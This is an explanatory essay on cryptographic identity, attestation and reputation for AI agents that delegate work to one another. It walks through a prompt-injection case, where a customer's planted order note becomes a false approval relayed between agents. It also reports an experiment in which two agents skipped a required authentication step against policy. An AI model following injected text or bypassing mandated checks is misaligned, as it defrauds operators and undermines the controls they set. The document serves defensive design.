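# Verified Agent Identity and Trust in the Messages Agents Send One Another

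## Knowing who sent a message and knowing whether to believe it

Verified agent identity is the result of a cryptographic check that a message or connection comes from the holder of a key bound to a named AI agent. An agent is a program in which a language model (a system that produces text by predicting what comes next) chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment service. Agents now hand work to one another, and an agent that receives a request must decide how much weight to give the sender's claims. Some designers have agents give those claims more weight when the sender passes an identity check. Whether and when the check justifies this is an open question in multi-agent security.

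### Agents, protocols and signatures

Agents delegate work to one another much as people in an office do. A planning agent passes a programming task to a coding agent, or a customer-service agent asks a payments agent to issue a refund. Some of these agents spend money without a person approving each transaction. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this part of their definition of an autonomous financial agent in *SoK*, a survey of the security of agents that trade and pay, and they list trust between agents as one of five dimensions of threat.

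Two protocols are in wide use. A2A (Agent2Agent), which Google published in April 2025 and which reached version 1.0 in March 2026, governs traffic between agents. MCP (Model Context Protocol) connects a model to its tools and data. Ghumare (2026), in the developer guide *A2A v1.0*, explains that MCP standardizes how an agent uses a tool, while A2A standardizes how one agent delegates work to another. Ghumare counts more than 150 organizations that support A2A. Anthropic, the AI company that introduced MCP, reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the MCP software kits in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

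Under A2A, an agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes its abilities and how to reach it. Other agents can then send it messages, track the state of the task and collect the results. The protocol deliberately hides the agent's tools, memory, model and plan from them, so companies can connect their agents without exposing how those agents work. An agent that receives a message therefore has to rely mostly on the sender's own account of what it did.

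The usual way to establish who sent a message is a public-key signature. An agent's operator generates two mathematically linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. The agent uses the private key to compute a short string, the signature, from the message, and anyone can check the signature against the message and the public key. If a single character of the message changes, the check fails, and nobody without the private key can feasibly produce a signature that passes. The public key is only a number, so an issuer has to vouch that it belongs to a particular agent, typically by signing a statement to that effect (a credential). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the benefit as non-repudiation, meaning the receiver can later prove that this message came from this sender.

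### A refund on order 81

*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026), a proposal for messages that carry evidence for their claims, gives an example in which agent A asks agent B to refund $120 on order 81. In the same message, A claims that a person named Alice approved refunds of up to $200 for this order, that the refund tests passed, and that A fetched the order from a given host.

If A signs the message and the signature checks out, B has good reason to think that the message came from whoever holds A's key, but it still has only A's word for the three claims. Planted text may have steered A, A's model may have reported a failed test run as a success, or another process may have obtained A's credential. In each case the signature is valid and B pays out. As Ghosh points out, authenticating the channel identifies the very party whose claims are in doubt.

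At least five separate questions are tangled up in that one message.

A signature identifies the agent that sent a message if the key belongs to only one agent, but keys are often shared. According to figures cited in *AI Identity*, a survey of standards and their gaps (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys (an API key is roughly a password for programs). From a shared key, the recipient can tell only that someone in the group sent the message. A claim inside the message, such as "I am your developer", doesn't verify identity, though a language model may act as if it did. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) documents conversations in which models, without any authenticated evidence, came to describe a user's privileged status as established.

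A key identifies its holder, but the software behind it may have changed since anyone last checked. The operator may have swapped the model, or somebody may have edited the system prompt (the standing instructions that shape what the model does). *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes making the program binary itself the agent's identity, so that only the committed code, run by the authorized user, can generate a valid proof. This proves much more than a signature alone, but it doesn't guarantee how the agent will behave, because the same model can produce different outputs from the same input. Otsuka and colleagues similarly write that the credentials cloud systems issue to running processes authenticate "the container and not the content".

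To judge whether A is usually reliable, B needs a track record or somebody's recommendation. In the experimental system of *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (2025), two agents from different organizations establish trust by exchanging signed credentials anchored in a shared ledger. The paper states that it assumes both sides trust the operation of the ledger and the bodies that issued the credentials. The cryptography therefore only extends existing trust in an issuer to the agent. Reliability also varies by subject. A could be dependable about which order it fetched but poor at judging whether a test suite ran properly. Language models also sometimes report tool results that never occurred, so an agent's account of its own work is weak evidence even if nobody has attacked the agent.

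**May A ask for this?** A could be genuine, unmodified and truthful and still have no authority over refunds. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example, a $100 expense reimbursement whose true status is "not approved". It describes the system with three separate structures: which agents can deliver messages to which, which sets of signers can jointly approve an action, and which agents can trigger the payment tool. An agent may pass on a signed approval without having the right to sign it, and having that right doesn't give an agent access to the tool. Qwen and Mistral models in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* also kept part of this distinction. When asked whether the user's new status had changed the user's access, they answered that it had not.

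Each of A's claims has a different best source, and in no case is it A. The best source for the approval is Alice or the system that recorded her answer; for the tests, it is the machine that ran them; and for the fetch, it is perhaps a network log. Even a formal approval doesn't guarantee that what it attests is true. In the reimbursement system of Zhu and colleagues, the payment tool verifies that an approval covers this exact action, is recent, and was endorsed by enough qualified signers. If the rule requires two signatures out of three, one compromised signer can't get a false approval through, but two can. The tool then pays because it has no independent access to the facts.

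### The argument for trusting verified senders

The case for letting identity raise trust needs an answer to all of these questions at once. Spelled out, it has six steps.

1. The signature shows that the holder of A's key sent the message.
2. The holder is the agent that somebody vetted, still in its vetted state.
3. That agent is reliable on this matter.
4. The content is the agent's own, and nobody else planted it.

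So the content deserves higher baseline trust, meaning the trust that B gives a message before examining what is in it.

5. Higher baseline trust lets B skip checks that it would otherwise run.
6. The checks saved are worth more than the credentials cost and the extra losses from bad messages that now get through.

This argument is reasonable even if its steps have exceptions, and people rely on versions of it every day. A receiver that is equally suspicious of a known supplier and an anonymous stranger ignores useful information. If verified agents send false claims less often than unverified ones, then a passed identity check is evidence about a message's content, though it doesn't prove any particular claim.

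The steps all have to hold, though. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the signature is valid and steps 2, 3 and 4 each hold 95% of the time, given the ones before, then all three hold about 86% of the time, and roughly one message in seven lacks the support B thinks it has. Many of those messages will still be true. But these averages make the argument look stronger than it is, because an attacker chooses which messages to corrupt, and will choose the ones where B has stopped checking and there is enough money to be worth taking.

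Computer scientists separated these inferences decades before anyone built an agent on a language model. *A Logic of Authentication* (Burrows, Abadi and Needham, 1990) sets out a small formal system for working out what the parties to a security protocol are entitled to conclude. "Believes" is a technical term in it, and a party believes X if it may act as though X is true. $K_A$ is A's public key, and $\{X\}_{K_A^{-1}}$ is a statement X signed with the matching private key. The first rule concerns origin.

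$$\frac{B \text{ believes } K_A \text{ is } A\text{'s key} \qquad B \text{ sees } \{X\}_{K_A^{-1}}}{B \text{ believes } (A \text{ said } X)}$$

The second deals with old messages that an attacker might replay. If B has reason to think X is fresh, for instance because it contains a number that nobody has used before, B may conclude that A still stands by X.

$$\frac{B \text{ believes fresh}(X) \qquad B \text{ believes } (A \text{ said } X)}{B \text{ believes } (A \text{ believes } X)}$$

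Only the third rule gets B to X itself.

$$\frac{B \text{ believes } (A \text{ controls } X) \qquad B \text{ believes } (A \text{ believes } X)}{B \text{ believes } X}$$

"Controls" means that A is an authority on X and that others should trust it about X. The standard example is a server whose job is to generate good encryption keys. Now let X be "Alice approved refunds up to $200 for this order". The signature lets B apply the first rule, and a fresh number lets B apply the second. To apply the third, B needs the premise that A is an authority on what Alice approved, which no signature supplies. Ordinarily Alice is that authority. Step 3 of the argument is a weaker, statistical form of B's premise.

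The second rule also assumes that A believes what it said. Burrows and colleagues state explicitly that the logic is sound only if every party believes the statements it generates as messages, and they don't attempt to deal with the authentication of an untrustworthy party. This limitation matters little for the key servers they had in mind, which send out what their own programs computed. For an agent that reads other people's text and then writes messages about it, the assumption is more or less step 4, and it's the one to worry about.

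### Why step 4 is harder for language models

Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. A payments program reads the amount from one field and the customer's name from another, and if the program is written properly, no name a customer types can run as a command. When programmers get this wrong, the program is open to SQL injection, an attack in which text entered in a web form runs as a command to the database. The well-understood fix is to send the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command.

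Prompt injection is text planted in what an agent reads that the agent then follows as an instruction. In an example from The Record, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve the candidate for interview. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns against equating this with SQL injection, despite the resemblance. The operator's instructions, the user's request and the CV all reach the model as one run of text, and according to the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), current models enforce no security boundary between the instructions and the data inside it. There is "only ever 'next token'", in the agency's words as quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, so prompt injection may never be fully curable in the way that SQL injection is. Training a model to tell instructions from data,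 or filtering what it reads, can reduce the number of successful attacks, but neither gives B the kind of guarantee that step 4 would need.

Suppose the customer writes in the notes field of order 81 that Alice has approved a refund and that any agent handling the order should report her approval. A fetches the order, its model accepts the note as true, and A writes to B that Alice approved. A uses the right key, has a clean record, and is entitled to request refunds. It runs the software that the vetting team examined, and a check of the running code would confirm this. Every identity check passes, even though the claim about Alice came from the customer.

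Someone who can look inside A could catch this to some extent. *What Guides the Agent?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent in A's position as honest but vulnerable, and presents a detector for it. The detector examines the model's attention weights, which govern how strongly each piece of output draws on each piece of input, to find the passage that drove a decision to use a tool. It then checks whether the source of that passage had the authority to direct the action. Across ten agent configurations, it caught about 93% of unauthorized actions and wrongly flagged about 7% of legitimate ones. This is useful to A's operator, although the tests covered tool use, not claims in messages to other agents. It does little for B, because the method needs access to the model's internals, which A2A does not expose. B would have to take the operator's word that the detector was running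 and had found nothing.

Ghosh observes that a false claim accepted by one agent becomes a premise for every agent downstream. If B issues the refund and tells an accounting agent that Alice approved it, the accounting agent sees a valid signature from B, which has its own credentials and a good record. Two signed messages now separate the accounting agent from the customer's note.

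## How an agent proves who it is and what software it runs

Suppose A has a key that no other agent shares, and B's operator has set up its checks properly. When the refund request for order 81 arrives, B can verify step 1, that the holder of A's key sent the message, with a routine that banks and websites have used for decades. Step 2, that the holder is the agent somebody vetted and is still in its vetted state, is much harder to verify, and most current identity schemes for agents provide little evidence for it.

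### One verification from start to finish

Before any message goes out, A's operator generates the key pair and sends the public key to an issuer, either the company's own certificate service or an outside body. The issuer checks that the request comes from A's operator, then signs a certificate, a short file containing A's name, A's public key and an expiry date. B's operator keeps a list of issuers whose certificates B accepts. Somebody at B's company chose those issuers, and no mathematical proof shows that they can be trusted.

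To send the refund request $m$, A adds the current time $t$ and a nonce $n$, a random number that A has never used before. A signs all three together, which produces $\sigma_A$, and attaches its certificate $c$ with the issuer's signature $\sigma_I$. Write $\mathrm{Ver}(pk, x, \sigma) = 1$ when the signature $\sigma$ on $x$ passes under the public key $pk$. B accepts the message as A's if

$$
\begin{aligned}
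&\mathrm{Ver}(pk_I, c, \sigma_I) = 1 \ \text{ and } \ pk_I \text{ is on B's list},\\
&\mathrm{Ver}(pk_A, (m,t,n), \sigma_A) = 1,\\
&t_{\text{now}} - t < \Delta \ \text{ and B has not seen } n \text{ before},\\
&c \text{ has not expired and the issuer has not revoked it},
\end{aligned}
$$

where $\Delta$ is the longest delay B tolerates. The issuer's signature ties the key to A's name, and A's signature ties the key to this exact request. The time and the nonce stop anyone who recorded the request from replaying it to collect another $120. It also matters that $m$ names B as the recipient. Otherwise anyone who receives A's signed request can pass it to a third agent, which will find a perfectly good signature from A.

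None of these conditions depends on what $m$ means. They hold just as well for a refund of $120,000.

Revocation is the weakest part of the routine in practice. An issuer that learns of a stolen key puts the certificate on a public list, but B has to fetch the list, and if it does so only once a day, the stolen key can work for up to another day. The usual alternative is to issue certificates that expire within an hour or so and stop renewing them when something goes wrong. This works against a thief who has copied the key, but much less well against an intruder inside A's machine, who receives each new certificate along with A until somebody notices. Agents also act fast. At a hypothetical rate of one $120 refund a second, an agent would issue $432,000 in refunds in an hour. Okta, Cloudflare and Ericsson were among the organizations that called for unique credentials and machine-speed revocation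 in filings to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

Many agents skip this routine and instead present an API key or a bearer token, strings that give anyone who has them access to a service. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, explains that neither one proves identity and that operators often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession partly fixes this by having the client also sign each request with a private key tied to the token, so a copied token is useless by itself. In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on keeping identity and access tokens away from attackers.

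The same blog post describes people who give an agent their own login. The service receives a valid credential and treats the request as Alice's, when a program sent it. Even step 1 fails here, although no one has broken any cryptography.

### What each scheme binds to the key

The certificate in the walk-through contained "A's name", but the schemes differ on what that name refers to. They also differ on whether the key signs the agent's messages or something else.

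In TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, normally only the server proves its identity. In mutual TLS, both sides present certificates and sign a record of the handshake, the exchange that opens the connection. They then derive shared secret keys that protect everything they send afterward. B can be confident that each later message came through A's end of the connection. But B holds the same keys and could have forged any of those messages itself, so it can't prove to an auditor, or to the accounting agent downstream, that A asked for the refund. Large installations often end the connection at a proxy in front of the agent. The certificate may then identify the proxy, and B is trusting whatever lies between the proxy and A.

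SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a framework for naming the programs a company runs and giving them keys, and SPIRE is software that implements it. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), lists the pair as one way to identify and authenticate agents. When a program starts, SPIRE looks up facts about it that the program can't choose for itself, such as the account under which Kubernetes (a widely used system for running software across many machines) launched it. SPIRE then issues a short-lived certificate for the name that matches those facts. The name is therefore tied to a place in the deployment, and any program the operator starts there receives it. An administrator can also make SPIRE require a particular software image, which begins to address step 2, but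 this check doesn't cover a system prompt that the program downloads after starting.

Ten copies of A working on ten orders will normally share one such name. If one of them has read the customer's planted note, B can't distinguish that copy from the other nine. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that engineers at a recent internet-standards meeting discussed this confusion between the identity of a piece of software and that of one running instance. The confusion gets worse when agents create subagents.

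Of these schemes, signed Agent Cards are probably the easiest to overestimate. A2A specifies how to sign the card, which lists an agent's skills and address. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) describes a working implementation in Kagenti, an open-source tool for managing agents on Kubernetes. When an agent starts, a helper program fetches a certificate from SPIRE, puts the card into a standard form (fixed order of fields, no stray spaces) and signs it with the matching private key. Kagenti then checks the certificate, reads the workload's name from it, and compares the name with the account that should be serving the card. If they don't match, strict mode marks the card as untrusted and can isolate the agent's network traffic, while audit mode logs a warning and leaves the card trusted.

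This stops an impostor from publishing a copy of the payment agent's card under another account, and it stops anyone from changing the address on the card in transit. The card's signature doesn't cover the $120 request, which is a separate message. Red Hat compares an unsigned card to a business card, on which anyone can claim to be a doctor. A signature from the agent's own key shows who issued the card, but the skills listed on it are still the agent's own claims and may never have been tested.

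Kagenti can also give agents with verified cards a permissive network policy and restrict the others to management traffic. This is a small example of a system that already loosens controls for agents that pass an identity check, although it loosens their network access and doesn't make B more willing to believe their messages.

HTTP message signatures, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standardized as RFC 9421 in 2024, apply to individual messages. The sender picks the parts of a request to cover, such as the address and certain headers, lists them in order and signs the list. To cover the body, the sender computes a hash of it (a short fingerprint that changes if any character does), places the hash in a header called Content-Digest, and includes that header among the signed parts. Without this step, the signature still passes after a proxy has changed $120 to $1,200 in the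 body. The standard has fields for a creation time, an expiry and a nonce, but the two sides must agree separately on whose key a given key identifier refers to.

A decentralized identifier (DID) is a name that an agent or its operator can create without anyone's approval. It points to a document containing the current public keys, often stored on a ledger that several organizations run jointly. Identity registries on public blockchains use a similar idea. On its own, a DID lets agent B confirm only that it is dealing with the same party as before. Further information about agent A, such as its role or owner, comes from verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that issuers make about the DID. A stores these credentials itself and sends B the relevant ones in a signed bundle, usually at the start of a conversation.

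| Scheme | What the key stands for | What the key signs | Signature on every message? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual TLS | The name in a certificate, often a host or service | The handshake that opens a connection | No |
| SPIFFE identity | A position in a deployment | Usually a TLS handshake | No |
| Signed Agent Card | In Kagenti, the workload that serves the card | A description of the agent | No |
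| HTTP message signatures | Whatever the two sides have agreed | Chosen parts of each request | Yes |
| DID with credentials | A self-issued name, plus what issuers attest about it | A bundle of credentials, usually at the start | Not unless the agents add one |

Operators can combine these methods, for instance by signing HTTP messages with a SPIFFE key, and it is sensible to do so. But a label such as "verified agent" in B's interface could refer to any of the table's five rows, and in four of them the refund request itself may carry no signature that B could show to anyone else.

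### When the language model runs the procedure

Ordinary software computes the signatures in all of these schemes, but each scheme also needs a way to decide which credential to ask for, when to check it and what to do if the check fails. The prototype in *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* left these decisions to the language model.

The team, mostly at the Technische Universität Berlin, built two security domains with two agents each. One domain used the agent framework LangChain and the other used AutoGen, and all the agents ran on OpenAI models. Every agent had a private key and a store of credentials, with its public keys on a test ledger that the Province of British Columbia operates. A new agent began with a basic credential, which established only that it belonged to its domain. It presented this to an issuing agent, which presented credentials in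 return and then granted a richer one covering, for example, a role or a permission. Agents in the other domain couldn't check a basic credential, because they lacked the keys of the system that had issued it. So when agents from different domains met over A2A, both had to show rich credentials, and each had to recognize the other's issuer.

Software tools did the signing and checking, but each agent's system prompt set out the order of the steps in plain English, and the model chose which tool to call and when. The designers chose this approach so that credentials could contain free text for a model to interpret, and so that agents could relax the procedure where the situation allowed, for example by using one-way authentication.

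The experiments covered three processes: authenticating an agent and then issuing it a credential in the LangChain domain, doing the same in the AutoGen domain, and authenticating across the two. The models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and the smaller versions of both. For each model, the two single-domain processes ran 100 times and the cross-domain process ran 10 times. The experiments measured how often each process finished, how long it took, and how many model calls and tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) it used.

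GPT-4.1 finished nearly every run in the AutoGen domain and across domains, but few in the LangChain domain, even though the system prompts were almost the same. Part of the difference came from how the two frameworks supply tools to the model. Some agents requested data they had already received. Others authenticated successfully but then waited forever instead of requesting the credential. Sometimes the two agents disagreed about which step they had reached. In several runs, the model dropped a required field or misspelled an attribute when passing along a credential, so the signature no longer matched.

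Most of these failures are safe. A garbled credential fails its check and nobody gets in. The exception was one run in which one agent failed to authenticate and both agents agreed that one-way authentication was enough. The credential was then issued, against the policy in the system prompt.

This happened in only one of more than 800 runs, but the experiment included no attacker. The two agents were cooperating, and one of them still talked its way past the check or let the other do so. An attacker who can't authenticate would propose the shortcut every time and argue for it. B's operator needs to know how often that would work, which the experiment didn't measure. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and current ones would very likely follow a procedure of this length more reliably.

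I would not put much weight on better models here, since there is a much simpler remedy.

Ordinary code can carry the credentials and enforce the order of the steps, and the Berlin team plans to move that work out of the model. This change should also save time, because nearly all of the delay came from the model. Looking up keys on the ledger and running the tools took less than 1% of the total time.

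The planned redesign leaves the model to interpret credentials, including those in free text, which seems risky. A signature protects a credential's wording from alteration, but that wording may contain an instruction. In the prototype, the issuer is itself a language-model agent that writes credentials after a conversation with the applicant. An applicant could persuade it to include such an instruction, and the resulting prompt injection would carry a trusted issuer's signature.

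### Attesting the software

An agent's operator can swap its model for a cheaper one without changing the agent's name, key or card. Remote attestation addresses this with signed proof of which software the agent is running. The proof is rooted in hardware or a build system.

The hardware version starts with measurement. Some processors can run a program, or a whole virtual machine, in a trusted execution environment, which shields its memory from the rest of the computer and from the computer's administrator. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are examples. As the software loads, the platform hashes each piece and folds the result into a running value. In a common design,

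$$r_k = H\big(r_{k-1} \,\|\, H(s_k)\big),$$

where $s_k$ is the $k$-th piece of software, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two strings. The final value $r$ depends on every piece and on the order of loading, and no program that loads later can set it back to a value of its choice.

B then sends A a fresh nonce $n$, and the hardware signs a report with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer:

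$$\text{report} = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{hw}}\big(r,\; n,\; H(pk_A)\big).$$

The nonce shows that the report is new. The hash of A's public key links the report to the agent that B is talking to. Without the hash, an attacker could run the genuine A on one machine, collect its report, and send messages from a different program on another.

Finally, B checks the manufacturer's signature and compares $r$ with an expected value $r^*$. Whoever vetted the software should supply $r^*$, using a build that produces exactly the same bytes every time. A match means that A is running the program they examined, including any bugs they missed. The method assumes that nobody has extracted the chip's signing key, and an operator who owns the machine is well placed to try.

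Agents are also harder to attest because a typical agent is a small program that sends text to a model on another company's servers. Attesting the machine that runs the program gives no information about the weights (the billions of numbers that make up the model). To cover the weights, the model's provider would have to attest its own machines, including their graphics processors, and publish a new expected value with each update. NIST notes that many people expect cloud deployments to benefit from hardware roots of trust, but also that people will keep running agents locally on their own computers.

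The cryptographic proof in *Binding Agent ID* has a similar limit, since it covers only the committed code.

Red Hat proposes a lighter method that attests where the software came from and needs no special processor. SPIRE establishes which workload is running now, but its check would still pass if an attacker broke into the build pipeline (the automated system that assembles and deploys software) and put an altered Agent Card into a genuine workload. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, would close this gap by signing the card at build time with a short-lived certificate tied to the pipeline that produced it. An impostor would then have to compromise both the running identity and the pipeline. Red Hat says it is exploring the Sigstore part, and Kagenti currently has only the SPIRE part. Even together, as described, the two would verify the card and its origin, but B would learn little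 about the model or the prompt.

### Why an injected agent still passes

A language model's output depends on three inputs that matter here. Write $W$ for the weights, $p$ for the system prompt and $x$ for everything else the agent has read in the session, including order 81 and its notes field. The agent's next message $y$ is then a draw from a probability distribution:

$$y \sim f_W(\,\cdot \mid p, x).$$

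An attestation of code and weights covers the program that runs $f$ and the numbers in $W$, but not $x$, which contains the customer's planted note. The hashes are the same before and after A reads the note, so B's comparison succeeds both times. The report is also accurate, because the vetting team approved A to read orders, and in that sense A is still in its vetted state when it tells B that Alice approved the refund.

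Measuring the system prompt would let B detect changes to it without seeing it. The prompt is mostly fixed text, so the vetting team can publish its hash. This would catch an operator who quietly deletes the rule about checking approvals, or an intruder who adds a new rule. If an agent fills in details such as the date or the user's name each time, the fixed template could be measured and the rest treated as part of $x$.

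Measuring $x$ itself is much less useful, because there is no expected value to compare it with. Nobody can publish in advance the hash of a session that includes order 81. B could ask A for the full text, check it against the attested hash, and might then find that the supposed approval sits in a field the customer wrote. That would be real evidence, but A2A keeps an agent's context private. And if B uses a language model to read the text, the planted note also reaches B.

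A more promising option is to attest where the text came from. A measured program could record that this session included an instruction from A's operator, a row from the order database and some free text from a customer, and B could apply stricter checks whenever outside text was present. Booth and colleagues list a similar idea among their areas of interest, which is to track the provenance of prompts and input data to inform decisions about what an agent may do. A refund agent's record would almost always show outside text, though, because nearly every order has a notes field. The record would be more useful for agents that rarely read anything from outside. It would also have to cover the agent's long-term memory, because a note that A saved last week can carry an injection into a newly started, correctly measured copy.

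Attestation can also let B verify that A's operator ran a defence, instead of taking the operator's word for it. For example, the operator can run the detector of Gao and colleagues inside the measured environment, which then signs the result. The detector can still make errors, and an attacker who knows about it will look for them.

### Standards at the end of 2026

Many standards cover parts of agent identity, but there is no settled way to combine them. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) opened its work on the problem with the February 2026 concept paper, which consists mostly of questions. Booth and colleagues ask what information an agent's identity should contain, whether it should be permanent or last only for one task, and whether it should be tied to particular hardware or software. They also ask how to limit the damage after a prompt injection. The candidate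 standards already exist and include SPIFFE, the access-control standard OAuth, and its companion OpenID Connect. The initial project covers agents inside an enterprise and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, so it would not cover A and B if they belong to companies with no prior relationship.

The response was large. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity program, told a conference that the centre received around 650 emails, most with dozens of pages attached, as reported in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Respondents disagreed on whether agents need new standards or an evolution of current ones, and the larger camp favoured evolution. The centre has decided to look at consumer uses as well. It has published a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity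 and Authorization*, the project's page. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that US federal agencies now use for AI.)

In October NIST followed with ten principles, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own accountable identity traceable to whoever launched it, minimal and revocable access, and a record of its actions that it can't alter. The principles also separate what an agent has permission to do from what it decides to try, which matters for an agent that has just read injected text. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. A practice guide with worked examples is still to come.

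The IETF is working on the underlying protocols. Its OAuth group and its group on workload identity across multiple systems (WIMSE) held a joint session at IETF 127 in San Francisco, and a separate session covered delegation and tracing agents' actions. Flanagan, who reports on these discussions, suspects that deciding when to use the mechanisms and what information to send through them will be at least as hard as designing them. She also worries about privacy, because an identifier that lets B recognize A across many transactions may let other services piece together what A's user has been doing and trying to achieve.

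China has taken a more centralized approach. Its first national standard on connections between agents, "Artificial Intelligence Agent Interconnection", has seven sub-standards and includes plans for a unified identity management framework for all AI agents, according to Biometric Update's *'Age of agentics' prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*, which cites the South China Morning Post.

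A common framework could settle which issuers to trust within one country, but across borders B's operator still has to choose. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* leaves open how to designate trustworthy issuers, and suggests adapting eIDAS, the EU regulation under which governments maintain lists of trusted issuers for people and companies. Even a well-run list would establish only whose signatures B should accept. B would still have to judge from an agent's record whether it does reliable work.

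## Reputation and vouching among agents

Suppose B has verified that the refund request comes from A and that A runs the software somebody vetted. Step 3 of the argument, that A is reliable on this matter, still requires evidence of how A has behaved. If B has dealt with A many times, it can consult its own records. Otherwise it has to rely on other agents' experience. Reputation is a score or record of an agent's past conduct, built from others' reports. Vouching is a statement by one named party that another is reliable at something. Agent C vouches for A when it tells B that A has always been honest, and a certificate that approves A for refund work is a formal kind of vouching.

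Reputation and vouching both depend on a stable identity. An agent that can change its name can leave a bad record behind, and an operator that keeps the name but swaps the model gives a new agent a record it never earned. Signatures stop outsiders from using an agent's name, but they don't stop the agent's own operator from renaming it or swapping its model.

### How EigenTrust turns ratings into scores

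The simplest reputation score averages everyone's ratings, which gives a liar's rating as much weight as an honest agent's. EigenTrust instead weights each rating by the rater's own score. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003) introduced it in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, for file-sharing networks in which strangers sent each other corrupted files.

Each agent $i$ keeps a balance for every agent $j$ it has dealt with, the number of satisfactory deals minus the number of unsatisfactory ones:

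$$s_{ij} = \mathrm{sat}(i,j) - \mathrm{unsat}(i,j).$$

It then sets negative balances to zero and divides by the total:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max(s_{ij},0)}{\sum_k \max(s_{ik},0)}.$$

Every agent therefore hands out exactly one unit of trust, however large its ratings are. The global scores $t$ come from repeating one calculation until the numbers settle:

$$t^{(k+1)} = (1-a)\,C^{\top} t^{(k)} + a\,p, \qquad t^{(0)} = p.$$

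Here $C$ is the matrix of the $c_{ij}$, and $p$ divides one unit among a few pre-trusted agents, which the network's operators have independent reasons to trust. The constant $a$ sets how much weight these agents get in each round. An agent with no positive balances uses $p$ as its ratings.

This example uses four agents with the invented balances below. B has never dealt with A, but C and D have each paid 80 of A's refund requests without trouble. C is the only pre-trusted agent, and $a = 0.1$.

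| Rater | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 0 | – | 50 | 50 |
| C | 80 | 10 | – | 10 |
| D | 80 | −3 | 20 | – |

C and D each give A 80% of their trust, and D's bad experience with B counts as zero. The calculation starts with all the trust at C. After one round, the scores for A, B, C and D are 0.72, 0.09, 0.10 and 0.09, and after two rounds they are 0.14, 0.01, 0.48 and 0.37. The swings shrink, and the scores settle at 0.406, 0.030, 0.337 and 0.227 after about 25 rounds.

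B now has some evidence about an agent it has never dealt with, and A ranks first. But the scores always sum to 1, so A could rank first just by being the least bad of the four. The score also doesn't depend on the kind of work that was rated, so it would be the same if A had earned its 80 good ratings for translating product descriptions.

The pre-trusted agents are there to deal with collusion. Suppose a group of dishonest agents give all their trust to one another, none of them is pre-trusted, and honest agents direct an amount $f$ of trust at the group. If $t_S$ is the group's total score, then once the numbers settle

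$$t_S = (1-a)(t_S + f), \quad\text{so}\quad t_S = \frac{1-a}{a}\,f.$$

With $a = 0.1$, the group can multiply the trust it receives from outside by at most nine, even with a million members. If no honest agent trusts any of them, they all score zero, so the group needs at least one member that does good work for honest agents.

### When the best-rated agent turns bad

Suppose someone now takes control of A, and every refund request A sends to C and D from then on is fraudulent. Suppose also that C and D discover each fraud immediately and record it, an assumption that favors the system.

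| Frauds against each of C and D | A's score | C's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.406 | 0.337 |
| 10 | 0.398 | 0.340 |
| 40 | 0.355 | 0.355 |
| 70 | 0.203 | 0.407 |
| 80 | 0 | 0.476 |

After 80 frauds of $120 each, worth $9,600 in total, A is still the highest-rated agent in the network by a small margin. B would see A's score as a good reason to pay.

The old balance is part of the problem, because each fraud cancels only one earlier good deal. Normalization makes it worse. When C's balance for A halves from 80 to 40, A's share of C's trust falls only from 80% to 67%, because C has few other agents to trust. In practice, C might not learn about a false approval until an audit weeks later, and A's score wouldn't change until then.

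If a network gives recent deals more weight, an agent's score falls faster after a fraud, but a dishonest agent can also recover faster by behaving well between frauds. *TrustGuard* (Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu, 2005) addresses this alternation with a score that combines current conduct, long-run conduct and a penalty for sudden drops, so that an agent loses trust faster than it gains it.

### Whether trust passes from one agent to the next

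Suppose B skips the global score and asks C, an agent it trusts, and C vouches for A. Whether B should trust A depends on what B trusts C to do, because C might pay invoices reliably but be a poor judge of other agents.

Jøsang and Pope (2005), in *Semantic Constraints for Trust Transitivity*, distinguish functional trust, which is confidence in somebody's work, from referral trust, which is confidence in somebody's recommendations. Trust passes along a chain if every link except the last is referral trust, the last is functional trust, and all of them concern the same purpose. So B should trust A with refunds if B has reason to rely on C's recommendations about refund agents and C knows A's refund requests firsthand. C also has to report its opinion honestly, and the opinion has to be current. If D vouches for A too, B needs to know whether D is just repeating C, so that it doesn't count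 C's 80 deals with A twice.

EigenTrust uses the same score to judge an agent's work and to weight its ratings of other agents. Kamvar and colleagues assume that agents honest about the files they provide will mostly be honest in their ratings. They also simulate an attack that exploits this assumption, in which some agents earn trust by serving good files and pass all of it to malicious partners.

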